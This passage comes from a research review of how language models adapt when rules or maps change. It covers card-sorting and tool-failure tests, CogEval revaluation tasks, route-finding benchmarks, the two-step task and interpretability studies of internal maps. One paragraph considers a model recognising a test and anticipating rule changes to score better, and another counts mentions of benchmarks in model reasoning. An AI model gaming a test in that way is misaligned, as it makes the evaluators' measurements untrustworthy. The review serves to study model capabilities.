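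Ye calculates set-shifting accuracy by multiplying together the shares of calls that go to the working group in each period after a possible change. An agent that sends half its calls to the working group in two successive periods scores 0.25, even if it completes every task. The table gives the average accuracy over 16 runs with ordinary instructions. It also gives the accuracy over eight runs in which Ye told the agent to keep using whatever had just worked, switch groups as soon as a tool failed, and avoid mixing groups. The last column gives the share of tasks completed under ordinary instructions after a change from B to C.

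| Model | Accuracy, ordinary instructions | Accuracy, told how to switch | Tasks completed after a change to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 39% |

GPT-5.5 had nearly the lowest accuracy under ordinary instructions but completed the most tasks. It usually found the working group but kept calling the others too. Its accuracy was only 0.28 even in control runs where B kept working after turn 40, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that it failed to shift. It hadn't been told to use only one group, and extra calls are a reasonable precaution when tools may fail. It could be selective when asked, and its accuracy then rose to 0.86. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved similarly in a smaller test, completing 99% of tasks after the change to C.

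The DeepSeek and Gemini results are better evidence of perseveration. Ye counts a return to the old group as perseveration only if the agent had already settled on that group. DeepSeek had settled on B in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10. In those runs, when the agent left out the working group after the change to C, it went back to B 100% of the time for DeepSeek and 93% for Gemini. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs, so most of its failures came from never forming a stable preference.

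The terse failure notice does not seem to explain the rigidity. When Ye changed it to say that the tool was temporarily unavailable, the accuracy of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek barely changed, though Ye tested this in only a handful of runs. The tool descriptions had a larger effect. In a cloud-storage version of the task, GPT-5.5 called all five tool groups per turn when Ye described them as complementary, but only about one when Ye described them as competing providers.

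No set-shifting results could be found for models newer than the ones Ye tested.

### Knowing that the rule will change

These findings conflict partly because the tests differ. Hao and colleagues' claim of human-level flexibility holds when models reason in writing about text cards, and for Claude also when the cards are images. It does not hold when the same models answer immediately. Ye's lowest scores are partly due to a measure that penalises extra tool calls.

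The effect of model generation is harder to judge because these researchers did not run the 2024 and 2025 models on the same version of the test. The 2024 models could already match people when asked to reason in writing, so training models to reason may have done more to make them use this ability without being asked than to create it. Among the newer models, the differences between developers' models are larger than the year of release could explain.

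All the card-sorting studies with published prompts told the model part of what it was supposed to work out. Haznitrama and colleagues named the Wisconsin test in their opening instructions and listed the features that could matter. They also said that an error meant either a mistake or a new rule, and that the model should keep sorting by a feature as long as it was right, which is close to a full strategy. They told their human participants about the rule changes too, so comparing the models with those participants is reasonably fair. Comparing the models with patients would be unfair, because patients normally have to discover for themselves that a rule can change.

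A model warned about rule changes still has to detect the error, stop using the old rule and work out the new one from feedback. This does test updating, but it is easier than when the model gets no warning and the old rule has worked ten times in a row. A model that recognised the test could in principle make it easier still by counting ten correct sorts and switching before feedback showed that the rule had changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet apparently did not do this, since it made slightly more than one perseverative error per rule change, and anticipating the changes would have prevented many of those errors.

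Ye did not give the agents a famous test they could recognise or warn them that their tools might fail. A search of their written reasoning found no mention of a benchmark, test or experiment in 35,095 passages from DeepSeek, and 37 mentions in 44,240 passages from MiMo, though a model could recognise a test without writing so. After the working group changed, DeepSeek left out the new one on 36% of turns. This fell to zero once Ye told it how to respond to a failed tool. Card-sorting prompts contain much the same advice, so a good score may overstate how readily a model will abandon a failed rule when nobody has suggested it might need to.

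## Navigating a described map and adapting when it changes

In card sorting, the feedback shows directly that the old rule has failed. On a map, a change can occur several steps beyond the choice it affects. If a door deep inside a building starts leading somewhere else, a visitor in the lobby has to work out whether to change their first turn. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, gave language models problems of this kind and concluded that the models of the time could not plan reliably. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was later much better than standard models at finding routes, though on maps that did not change.

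### Six rooms and two chests

The simplest CogEval prompt describes a lobby with two doors. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, where a chest holds $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, where a chest holds $50. The model has to say which room to choose from the lobby to make the most money, and the answer is room 2.

A second message then changes either the rewards or the connections between rooms. In the reward change, the story resumes in room 3, and the chest in room 5 now holds $100, while the one in room 6 still holds $50. In the connection change, the chests stay the same, but room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 leads to room 5. Room 1 becomes the best first choice in both cases, because it leads to $100 after the reward change and to $50 instead of $10 after the connection change.

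The story resumes partway along the route so that the model never reads that someone entered room 1 and came out with $100. It has to combine the old fact that room 1 leads to room 3 with the new fact about what lies beyond room 3. If it repeats the choice that paid best before, it answers room 2 and is wrong both times.

Using both changes also separates two kinds of stored knowledge. One learner might store only how much each first choice has paid. Another might store where each first choice leads and look up the rewards when it has to choose. The second kind of record is a successor representation, which Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, describe as a table of expected future visits. Let *M*(*s*, *s*′) be the expected number of visits to room *s*′ after entering room *s*, and *R*(*s*′) the reward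 in room *s*′. Leaving out the usual discount for distant rewards, the value of entering room *s* is

*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s*′) *R*(*s*′), summed over all rooms *s*′.

At first, room 1 leads to room 5 and room 2 leads to room 6, so *V*(1) = 10 and *V*(2) = 50. When the chest in room 5 goes up to $100, the same table gives *V*(1) = 100, and the learner correctly switches to room 1. If the doors change instead, the table is out of date and still gives 10 and 50, although the true values are now 50 and 10. Only a learner that works through the connections again gets both answers right.

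| Situation | Stores past payoffs | Stores destinations | Replans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | room 2 | room 2 | room 2 |
| Room 5 now holds $100 | room 2 (wrong) | room 1 | room 1 |
| Rooms 3 and 4 lead to different rooms | room 2 (wrong) | room 2 (wrong) | room 1 |

In these examples, room 1 is correct after both changes, so a model could pass by changing its answer whenever the prompt mentions a change. A change that should make no difference, such as raising the value of the chest in room 5 to $30, would expose that strategy. A model that guessed between the two rooms would also be right half the time.

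Other follow-up messages test shortcuts and detours, which Tolman and later researchers used to find out whether an animal had learned a map. In a shortcut prompt, a new door in the lobby opens into room 7, which leads directly to room 6. In a detour prompt, the usual door to the room with the most money is blocked, but a new route runs through rooms 7 and 8 to room 6. Some versions add a portal that can take the player to any room. The shortcut prompt is slightly ambiguous because the question is only which room leads to the most money, and room 2 still leads to the same $50 by a longer route.

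### The full CogEval experiment

The six-room map is one of six graphs, meaning sets of places or people with connections between them. The others are a small branching tree, a longer version of the six-room map in which moves have uncertain results, and three community graphs. A community graph has clusters with many connections inside them and few between them. Momennejad and colleagues took the graphs from experiments in which people had learned them from pictures or videos.

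The graphs appeared in three domains (numbered rooms, unordered places and social ties) so that success would not depend on one kind of story. Of the 15 task conditions, five asked for a route or a best choice on an unchanged map, two changed rewards, two changed connections, four offered shortcuts and two required detours. Two of the shortcut conditions also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The models ran at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. The plan was to collect 30 responses per prompt and temperature from the three OpenAI models and one from each of the others.

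To separate the influence of these factors, they fitted a logistic regression. If *p* is the probability that a model gets an answer right, the regression has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + model + graph + domain + condition + temperature + interactions.

Each named term is the amount a factor adds to or subtracts from the log odds of a correct answer. An interaction lets the effect of one factor depend on another, for example if changing a reward lowers accuracy more on one graph than on another. The graph explained the most variation (a chi-squared statistic of 3,432), followed by the model (2,358) and the condition (2,080). Temperature had no detectable effect (1.3). The interaction between graph and condition was large, so a model's success with a shortcut or a detour on one map poorly predicted its success on another.

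The table gives mean scores, where 1 is perfect, for three of the better models.

| Condition | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step path | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Two-step path | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Three-step path | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| *n*-step path, up to the longest on the graph | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Reward revaluation | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Policy revaluation | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
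| Transition revaluation | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Shortcut, new door | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Detour, new door | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

GPT-4's scores on unchanged maps fall faster as paths get longer than occasional errors at individual steps would explain. If it got each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete 97% of three-step paths, but it completed 55%. Recognising that two places are connected is evidently much easier for it than choosing connections that lead to a distant goal, unless the longer paths also came from harder graphs.

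The revaluation scores are harder to interpret. In transition revaluation, where the connections change, GPT-4 scored 0.60. That would be little better than guessing if every question had two options, but questions on larger graphs can have more. Reward revaluation and policy revaluation both involve a change in rewards. According to the paper's brief descriptions, the goal has changed in reward revaluation and the model must find a new "path", while in policy revaluation it must find a new "policy". GPT-4 scored 0.67 on reward revaluation and only 0.21 on policy revaluation. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, so the low score could mean that GPT-4 had trouble revising several choices at once. It could also reflect a different mix of graphs.

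Asking the models to reason step by step did not help consistently. It raised GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to a perfect 1.00 on shortcuts through a new door, but GPT-4 scored 0.50 on shortcuts through a portal with the instruction and 0.54 without it.

### Invented connections, detours and loops

GPT-4 failed most strikingly on community graphs. Asked for the shortest path to a place one cluster away, it failed all 30 times at temperature 0 and succeeded at most 10% of the time at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.

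Momennejad and colleagues report that the models used connections that did not exist on these graphs, gave needlessly long routes, or went round in loops. More than 20% of GPT-4's four-step plans included an invented connection. Sometimes a model gave a route of several steps to an adjacent place. But the models did well when asked to list which places were connected, so they had not simply misread the description.

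They suspect that the models succeeded on simple maps by using routes already present in the prompt. The six-room prompt lists both routes in full, and after a change the model needs to edit only one step. On the larger graphs, the prompt lists single connections, and the model has to assemble the route itself. The number of places does not explain the pattern, since the models did worse on a seven-place tree than on the larger map of parallel routes, and worse on a 15-place graph with three dense clusters than on a 16-place graph with four better-connected clusters.

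Breadth-first search, known for decades, reliably finds such routes. The player writes down the starting place, then every place one step away, then every new place two steps away, until the goal appears. By recording where each place was reached from, the player can trace the shortest path backwards. On a 15-place graph, this record has at most 15 entries. In a supplementary experiment, Momennejad and colleagues described this method to GPT-4 in the prompt, along with depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as possible before backing up. GPT-4 still did not carry out the methods reliably. The descriptions helped somewhat with paths inside a cluster, but for paths to the next cluster, only breadth-first search at a temperature of 0.5 gave a slight improvement.

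In another supplementary test, GPT-4 had to divide 15 points into groups so that the number of connections within groups exceeded what chance would produce by as much as possible. Unlike in route-finding, it did better when the connections inside each cluster were dense than when they were sparse. The two results need not conflict, because dense connections make a cluster obvious, with the same names appearing together repeatedly, but also give a traveller more wrong turns to consider.

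### How much the CogEval results can support

Momennejad and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that the models do not understand cognitive maps and therefore cannot plan consistently. The results are strong evidence that the models cannot plan consistently, at least for the models of 2023, but weaker evidence that they do not understand the maps, because a model could represent the connections correctly and still search them badly. Studies of internal representations address that possibility more directly. Momennejad and colleagues also cite early evidence that dividing the work among several calls to GPT-4 improves planning.

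No people were tested on the text prompts. A person who read a list of connections among 15 places once, without drawing a map, might also invent a connection or miss the shortest route. The original experiments don't provide this comparison, because their participants learned the maps gradually, one place at a time, and had to show that they had learned them before the test began, while the models had to answer at once from a written description.

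The reporting is also inconsistent. The number of models is eight in the abstract, nine in the columns of a results table, and ten in that table's caption. The chi-squared statistic for domain is 304 in the text and 459 in the table, and the one for graph is 3,432 in the main paper and 7,247 in the supplement. In every version, graph, model, condition and domain mattered and temperature did not, so these discrepancies don't change the broad findings, but they do make small differences between scores untrustworthy.

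The number of repetitions for each combination of factors ranged from 1 to 30, with an average of 7.1, so the means for different conditions may draw on different mixtures of graphs. The paper also labels the spread of each mean a standard error, but the values are far too large for that and are probably standard deviations. For example, GPT-4's shortcut score of 0.56 has a reported standard error of 0.40. Scores between 0 and 1 with that mean have a standard deviation of at most about 0.50, so a standard error of 0.40 would imply only one or two dialogues.

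In 2023, the models were unlikely to have seen these tasks in training. The human experiments had used no text, and GPT-4 could not describe their design or draw the maps when given a reference to the figures. Momennejad and colleagues then published all their prompts online. Any later model may have been trained on them, so a high score on the original prompts would now be weak evidence of planning. New maps with the same structures would be a better test.

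### Route-finding in newer models

*GameTraversalBenchmark* (Nasir, James and Togelius, 2024) tested route-finding on 150 game maps drawn as grids of text characters. A model received the map, its own position, a list of the tiles it could walk on and the coordinates of an objective. It had to write out the whole sequence of moves (up, down, left or right) before seeing where they led. It then started toward the next objective from wherever it had ended up. Most maps had three to eight objectives.

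A player earns 200 points for stopping exactly on an objective, 100 for stopping one tile away, and fewer for stopping a few tiles away. It loses 100 points for stopping eight or more tiles away, and one point for each move or malformed answer. The total is rescaled to a range of 0 to 100. This scoring gives generous credit for near misses, so the share of objectives reached exactly is easier to interpret. If every objective were 20 moves away, a player that always stopped one tile short would score about 67 without reaching any.

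| Player | Score | Objectives reached exactly |
|---|---|---|
| o1, single run | 67.8 | 50% |
| o1-mini, single run | 61.4 | 47% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, second attempt allowed | 52.1 | 22% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 45.0 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0 | 8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 28.7 | 5% |
| Random moves, with length set by distance | 18.0 | 1% |

Most of the smaller models scored below the random player, which at least made about the right number of moves. o1 reached more than twice as many objectives as GPT-4-Turbo, even when GPT-4-Turbo could retry any objective it missed. This is good evidence that long written reasoning helps with route-finding, although each reasoning model had only one run. o1 still missed half the objectives. Some of its errors may have come from misreading the map, because a model receives the grid as one long string and must work out which characters are above or below others.

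Nasir and colleagues kept every map fixed, so their results do not show whether o1 would have replanned after a change. A model that can compute a route should in principle be able to compute a new one, but it first has to detect that the old route no longer works.

*Planning with the Views* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that planning can still fail when the map consists of images. The study tested 13 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, in 3D scans of real rooms. The two easier tasks were multiple choice, with four options. In one, the model chose the view that a series of camera movements would produce, and in the other, it chose the movements that connected two views. In the planning task, the model saw a target view and could move the camera for ten turns. It then had to give the camera position for the target view to within half a metre and the camera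 direction to within 30 degrees.

| Model | Predict the view | Identify the movements | Locate the target view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 53% | 51% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 49% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35% | 42% | 11% |
| Random answers | 23% | 26% | 1% |

Guessing among four options succeeds about a quarter of the time, so the raw scores overstate the gap between the easier tasks and the planning task. If GPT-5.4 Pro guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, its 53% means that it knew about 38% of the answers, which is still nearly twice its score on the planning task. More than 90% of the successes on the planning task came only after the target view had become observable, so the models were mostly exploring until they saw it. Allowing 30 turns instead of ten raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 20% but Gemini 3.1 Pro's only to 23%.

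Wang, Li and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on routes assembled from its own exploration, and its success on the planning task rose from 2.5% to 47.8%. This kind of network can therefore do better than the low scores of much larger models suggest. Those scores are also weak evidence about performance on text graphs, where a model does not have to recover the layout from pictures.

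One proposed explanation for planning failures is that step-by-step reasoning looks only one move ahead. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) compares agents that choose the best-looking next action with agents that first work out each action's later consequences. Both kinds have full information about where actions lead. As the required sequence of actions gets longer, performance falls quickly for the first kind and more slowly for the second.

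The six-room map shows why. Rooms 1 and 2 look the same from the lobby, and only the chests two rooms further on distinguish them. But the comparison defines reasoning as choosing by local evaluation, and a long chain of thought can also include looking ahead. A reasoning model can write out both routes and compare the chests before choosing. The result applies to models that do not look ahead, and it does not establish how often current models do.

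### The two-step task

CogEval changes the map once and requires a new choice. The two-step task instead tests planning over a long series of choices, with small surprises throughout. In a common version, a player chooses a spaceship to planet X or planet Y. The ship reaches the chosen planet 70% of the time (a common transition) and the other planet 30% of the time (a rare transition). On arrival, the player chooses one of two aliens to trade with and receives either treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

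Suppose the player takes the ship to Y, lands on X by a rare transition and finds treasure. A player acting from habit takes the ship to Y again, because that choice ended in a reward. A player who plans ahead switches to the ship to X, because the treasure was on X and that ship is more likely to get there. If the same journey ends in junk, the habitual player becomes less likely to choose Y, while the planner stays with Y because X now looks worse.

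| Last journey | Habit | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, treasure | repeat | repeat |
| Common transition, junk | switch | switch |
| Rare transition, treasure | repeat | switch |
| Rare transition, junk | switch | repeat |

Psychologists measure this with the probability of repeating the first choice. Suppose each player repeats it 80% of the time where the table lists "repeat" and 40% of the time where it lists "switch". For the habitual player, treasure raises the probability by 40 percentage points after either kind of transition. For the planner, treasure raises it by 40 points after a common transition and lowers it by 40 after a rare one. The interaction of reward and transition is the effect of treasure after a common transition minus its effect after a rare one, which is 80 points for the planner and zero for the habitual player.

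People usually show a mixture of the two patterns, and the mixture depends on circumstances. In *When models matter* (2026), people whose training alternated more between the starting states later planned more than people whose training was more repetitive. Human performance on this task is therefore not a fixed standard for judging a model.

Some researchers also doubt that the task cleanly separates habit from planning. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* argues that a simple choice between the two cannot explain what people do. Castro Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) point out that behaviour that looks habitual may come from misunderstanding the task. A player who thinks the ship's destination is irrelevant may be planning carefully, but from a mistaken idea of how the task works. Task comprehension is therefore a problem with human subjects too.

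### Planning-like choices in language models

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave the two-step task to the largest GPT-3 model, which predates ChatGPT, in 200 runs of 20 journeys each. After a rare transition, GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its first choice if it had found treasure and more likely to if it had found junk. Both effects are consistent with planning. Binz and Schulz found this hard to reconcile with GPT-3's performance on three trick questions, because it gave the quick wrong answer that tempts people on all three. They also warned that GPT-3's behaviour might change if the prompt were written differently.

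*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) gave the same task to 35 models as one of seven psychology experiments. It scored planning by the interaction of reward and transition, rescaled so that random choices score 0 and the average person scores 1. The proprietary models that could do the task scored at least as high as people, and GPT-4 scored significantly higher. Scores rose with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but using more training data or including computer code had no clear effect.

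Written reasoning also raised the score. Asking five models to break the problem into smaller steps increased it by 65% on average, and asking them to identify the general principles first increased it by 119%. Coda-Forno and colleagues call this an initial observation.

In this version of the task, models collect the same amount of treasure on average whether they choose by habit or by planning. GPT-4's score therefore describes how it chose, and a higher score does not mean that a model collected more treasure.

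The wording of the prompt could also explain all these results. A sample prompt in *CogBench* lists earlier journeys, saying for each that the player boarded the spaceship to planet Y, arrived at planet X and received treasures. Each ship is named after the planet it usually reaches. A model could follow the rule "choose the planet name that last appeared with treasure, and avoid the one that last appeared with junk". It would then choose the ship to X after treasure on X and the ship to Y after junk on X, whichever ship it had taken before. These choices match the planning column of the table exactly, although the rule ignores how often each ship reaches each planet. Giving the ships names unrelated to the planets would show whether the models had learned which ship usually reaches which planet.

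The planning pattern is also weak evidence of how a system acquired its behaviour. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), researchers trained a neural network with a model-free method, the kind of learning usually associated with habit, but the network produced the pattern that psychologists attribute to planning. Training may have taught it to use the task's structure, and if so, the pattern fairly describes its choices. But the pattern alone doesn't show whether a system is searching through possible futures or using a learned response that gives the same answers.

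A later variant removes the chance transitions. Demircan and colleagues had Llama 3 70B play 100 games of 30 rounds in which each first choice always led to the same place and each second choice always paid the same reward. The model chose at random in the first seven rounds of each game to see more of the options. It then earned more than random choices would and often found the best route, while the 8B version stayed near chance.

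The task had no rare transitions, so Demircan and colleagues could not use the usual measure of planning. They instead compared how well different learning rules predicted Llama's choices. The best was Q-learning, a habit-like rule that gradually passes the value of a later reward back to the choices before it. Its error score was 2,729, compared with 2,864 for a rule based only on immediate rewards. They did not fit a planning rule. When rewards and connections are fixed, a planner and a well-trained Q-learner end up making the same choices, so the result shows that delayed rewards influenced Llama's choices, but not that Llama chose by habit.

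The same researchers gave Llama 3 70B a long sequence of place names from a random walk through a 15-place community graph, without describing the graph. After about 100 moves, the model predicted the next place as accurately as possible. This method is closer to how people learn a map than CogEval's descriptions are. The result also fits the finding that models could list the connections in a community graph and still fail to find a route, because predicting the next place requires knowing only which places are neighbours.

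We could not find any results for a reasoning model on the two-step task. In a related study, Botos, Kumar and colleagues tested how well a reasoning model, model-free learners and a model-based planner each matched the behaviour and brain activity of people learning new games (*Human-like learning in reasoning models*).

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a different task to test whether people and newer models switch goals when a better one is available. The indifference point, which measures how reluctant a player is to leave its current goal, averaged 3.2 for people, 2.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.6 for GPT-5. Individual people varied enough that both models fall within the ordinary human range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched only once in each of 10 runs and never in the other 30, which was too seldom to calculate an indifference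 point. Its persistence resembles a habit, but a player can also stay with a goal because it expects to lose more than it gains by switching. Unlike the six-room prompts, the task does not show whether the model had worked out where each choice would lead.

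## Evidence from inside the models for cognitive maps

The CogEval results leave open whether the models of 2023 lacked a cognitive map or had one and searched it badly. Researchers can investigate such questions more directly when a model's weights are published. They can record the numbers the network computes, change some of them and see how its answers change.

### Splicing two prompts together

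Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, studied 11 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 series, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt stated two relationships among three people or things and asked about a third that followed from them. For example, one prompt said that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, then asked whether Carol's grandmother is Alice. The 14 settings included family trees, comparisons of age and height, compass directions, genes that activate or repress one another, and variables that are equal or unequal.

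Qin and colleagues required one-word answers and switched off the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, so the models had to combine the relationships inside the network rather than in a chain of thought. In most settings, models with more than about ten billion parameters answered reliably. They also succeeded when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they did not depend on familiar names.

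A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers (a vector) and updates it layer by layer. When the model reaches the question, it can use the relationship statements only through the vectors at those earlier tokens. Qin and colleagues recorded these vectors for different prompts and combined some from one prompt with the rest from another to form a mosaic. They held the mosaic fixed, asked a question and compared the answer with the predictions of different theories of how the model stores the relationships. This is stronger evidence than showing that a separate program can read a fact from the vectors, because the model itself has to use the altered information.

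### Names and roles

Suppose the main prompt says that Beth is Alice's daughter and Carol is Beth's, and a second prompt says that Eve is Daisy's daughter and Fiona is Eve's. Qin and colleagues replaced the vectors at the first mention of Beth with those at the first mention of Eve. The model then named Alice as Eve's mother, treated Carol as Eve's daughter, and still identified Carol as Alice's granddaughter. This suggests that the model had not stored the relationship as a fact about Eve, because the transplanted vectors would then have carried the information that her mother is Daisy.

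Eve had taken Beth's place in the family, which means the model stores the family's structure separately from the names. The second mention of Beth was still there, and when asked for Alice's daughter, the model split its probability between Beth and Eve.

A simpler explanation would be that the model stores the words in order and interprets them only when it is given a question. Under this explanation, the mosaic would read "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol", which does not imply that Carol is Eve's daughter. Qin and colleagues also swapped the position information attached to Alice and Beth, and the answers barely changed.

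The next experiment tested how a name and a role combine. The proposal was that the vectors for a person are approximately a sum,

*a*(name, role) ≈ *f*(name) + *g*(role),

where *f* depends only on the name and *g* only on the role. To isolate the roles, Qin and colleagues used two prompts in which Daisy was first the grandmother and then the granddaughter. Subtracting one set of Daisy's vectors from the other cancels *f*(Daisy) and leaves

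*g*(granddaughter) − *g*(grandmother).

Adding this difference to Alice's vectors should make the models treat her as the granddaughter, and subtracting it from Carol's should make them treat Carol as the grandmother. The models did answer as if the two had swapped places, although neither had appeared in the prompts used to compute the difference.

The swap worked in most settings but failed in some that involve order, including east and west, north and south, and ahead and behind. Qin and colleagues suspect that later tokens hold copies of the original information, which conflict with the edited vectors. The experiment could not detect a swap in the equality settings, because exchanging two equal variables changes nothing.

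### Combining links early or late

A model could combine the two relationships prospectively or retrospectively. In prospective composition, it combines them as it reads, so by the time it reaches Carol, it has inferred that she is Alice's granddaughter and stores her position relative to everyone before her. In retrospective composition, it stores only the separate links and combines them when a question requires it.

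To distinguish the two, Qin and colleagues used prompts that differed only in the first link. In the control prompt, they replaced only the vectors for the second relationship phrase and for Carol with those from the donor prompt.

| Source | First link | Second link | Carol's relation to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control prompt | Alice has daughter Beth | Beth has daughter Carol | granddaughter |
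| Donor prompt | Alice has mother Beth | Beth has daughter Carol | sister |
| Mosaic, if composition is retrospective | from control | from donor | granddaughter |
| Mosaic, if composition is prospective | from control | from donor | sister |

The models generally gave the control prompt's answer, so the vectors for Carol mainly encoded her link to Beth rather than her position in the whole family.

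There were exceptions, mostly in family trees. When Qin and colleagues swapped the control and donor prompts, Gemma 3 27B followed the donor on some two-step questions and the control on another, using the same mosaic. It also had trouble with the relationship between Beth and Carol, which was identical in both prompts. If Carol's vectors had carried only a copy of the donor's first link, that question should have been unaffected. A stored position for Carol would explain the trouble, because it would no longer fit with Beth's. Llama 3.1 70B also departed from the usual pattern, even before the swap. The models probably store some prospective information alongside the links, and Qin and colleagues do not know what determines which of the two a model uses.

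Retrospective composition should help a model adapt when a connection changes. The mosaic is similar to transition revaluation, and if a model had stored only Carol's final position, that position would be out of date after the change. However, Qin and colleagues replaced the old link inside the network, whereas in a prompt the old link stays in the text and the model also has to recognise that the new one overrides it.

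### Planting a false memory

Attention retrieves information using pairs of vectors, called keys and values, that the network computes for each token. A key determines whether attention selects a token, and the value is the information it retrieves from that token. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model would need to use Beth's name to find her role, move from that role to the mother's, and then retrieve the mother's name. Names should therefore matter in the keys at the start of this process and in the values at the end.

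Qin and colleagues tested this by averaging keys or values over 100 prompts with different names, which removes information about any particular name. The models still answered correctly when names remained only in the keys of earlier layers and the values of later ones, but failed when the two were swapped. Gemma 3 27B needed name information in only about 1% of its keys and values in the family-tree setting, compared with 11% in the gene setting.

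They then replaced the values that supplied Alice's name with those that supplied Daisy's. The model still identified Beth as Alice's daughter but now named Daisy as Beth's mother. The answers conflict because the model uses different entries for the two questions. To answer "Who is Alice's daughter?", it finds Alice by a key, which was unchanged, and retrieves Beth's name. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", it has to retrieve the mother's name, and the edited value supplies Daisy. For yes-or-no questions, which already contain both names, editing keys changed the answers in both directions.

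Some edits failed, particularly in the settings that compared speeds or compass positions, possibly because information elsewhere in the network compensated. In some tests, the model could answer using either the selected entries or all the others, so the selected entries are enough to retrieve names but are not the only place the information exists.

### Exploration and shortest-path training

How a network learns may influence whether it forms a map. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained small, 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on four-by-four grids. Each place had an arbitrary two-letter name that changed from grid to grid, so the models could not memorise a layout.

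One model learned to predict the next direction and place in random walks of 120 steps. By the eighth of its 12 layers, a linear formula could recover a place's row and column from the model's vectors with an R² of about 0.93, where 1 is perfect. To test whether the model used this information, Baumgartner and colleagues set the vectors for earlier direction words to zero and asked it to complete loops of four to 12 steps. Accuracy was near zero when they did this in early layers but 100% from layer 8 on, because by then the model had converted the directions into positions and no longer needed the direction vectors.

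The exploring model did not always use its map. It solved simple back-and-forth loops in its first two layers, partly by attending to the previous place. With only two or three steps of context, it strongly favoured turning back, and its next step was always valid. Accuracy fell to 71% at around 11 steps, then rose above 96% beyond 30, when the model had seen enough of the grid to rely on its map.

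Another model learned to give shortest routes after reading a walk that visited all 16 places exactly once. It solved every problem of this kind but depended on the direction words through all 12 layers. On five-by-five grids, it found only 3.6% of the routes from one edge to the opposite edge. These routes can require four moves in the same direction, which was impossible on the training grids. Further training on partial random walks raised its accuracy on edge-to-edge routes to 78%, but its average on five-by-five grids was still only 42%. The model still depended on the direction words after this training.

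Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that exploration encourages maps and goal-directed training encourages narrower methods. That is plausible, but the training also differed in other ways. The exploring model had to predict the whole walk, while the route-finding models were scored only on the route. The model that later saw random walks had already learned its method from complete walks, so the experiment does not show what it would have learned from random walks alone.

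The exploring model predicted a valid next step on five-by-five grids with 98.3% accuracy. This task is much easier than finding a shortest route, so the score cannot be compared with the other models' route scores. The model may have formed coordinates because its places always lay on a grid. A list of links may better suit family trees and social networks, which have no rows and columns.

### Writing out the search on larger grids

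In *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to write out a search before giving a route through a grid described in text. They call the written search a cognitive map, although it is a chain of thought and not an internal representation like those above.

In one example, the start is at (0,0), the goal at (3,2), walls block (1,1) and (2,2), and there is a pit at (3,0). The model writes down the squares it can reach after each step:

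| Step | New squares |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0,1), (1,0) |
| 2 | (0,2), (2,0) |
| 3 | (1,2), (2,1) |
| 4 | (3,1) |
| 5 | (3,2), the goal |

The branch through (1,2) does not reach the goal. Tracing back from the goal gives the only route, which is right, right, up, right, up. In this experiment, an ordinary chain of thought listed only the squares on the correct route, so the model had to choose correctly at every fork without first examining the alternatives.

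Kim and colleagues trained the models on 50,000 grids of up to 10 by 10 and tested them on 3,000 grids of up to 20 by 20. Each method in which the model wrote out squares had two versions, one working forward from the start and one working backward from the goal. The table gives the better of the two results for each task. In the step-by-step task, the model received feedback after every move and only had to reach the goal, not find the shortest route.

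| Text before the answer | Complete shortest route | Goal reached step by step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 32.1% |
| Squares on the route | 26.5% | 33.9% |
| Search tree | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Search tree with dead ends marked | 70.5% | 88.5% |

The test grids ranged from 2 to 20 in both width and height, so about 22% of them were within the training range. A model that solved all of these and no others would score 22%, close to the 19% for the model that wrote nothing. Writing the search tree clearly helped beyond that range, though performance still declined as the problems became harder.

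Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o and o1 all failed to produce useful search trees after seeing up to four examples in the prompt. When Kim and colleagues did not prescribe a method, o1 solved up to 38% of the grid problems. That result is from 2024, and no newer reasoning model appears to have a published score on these problems.

### Holding the links and failing to search them

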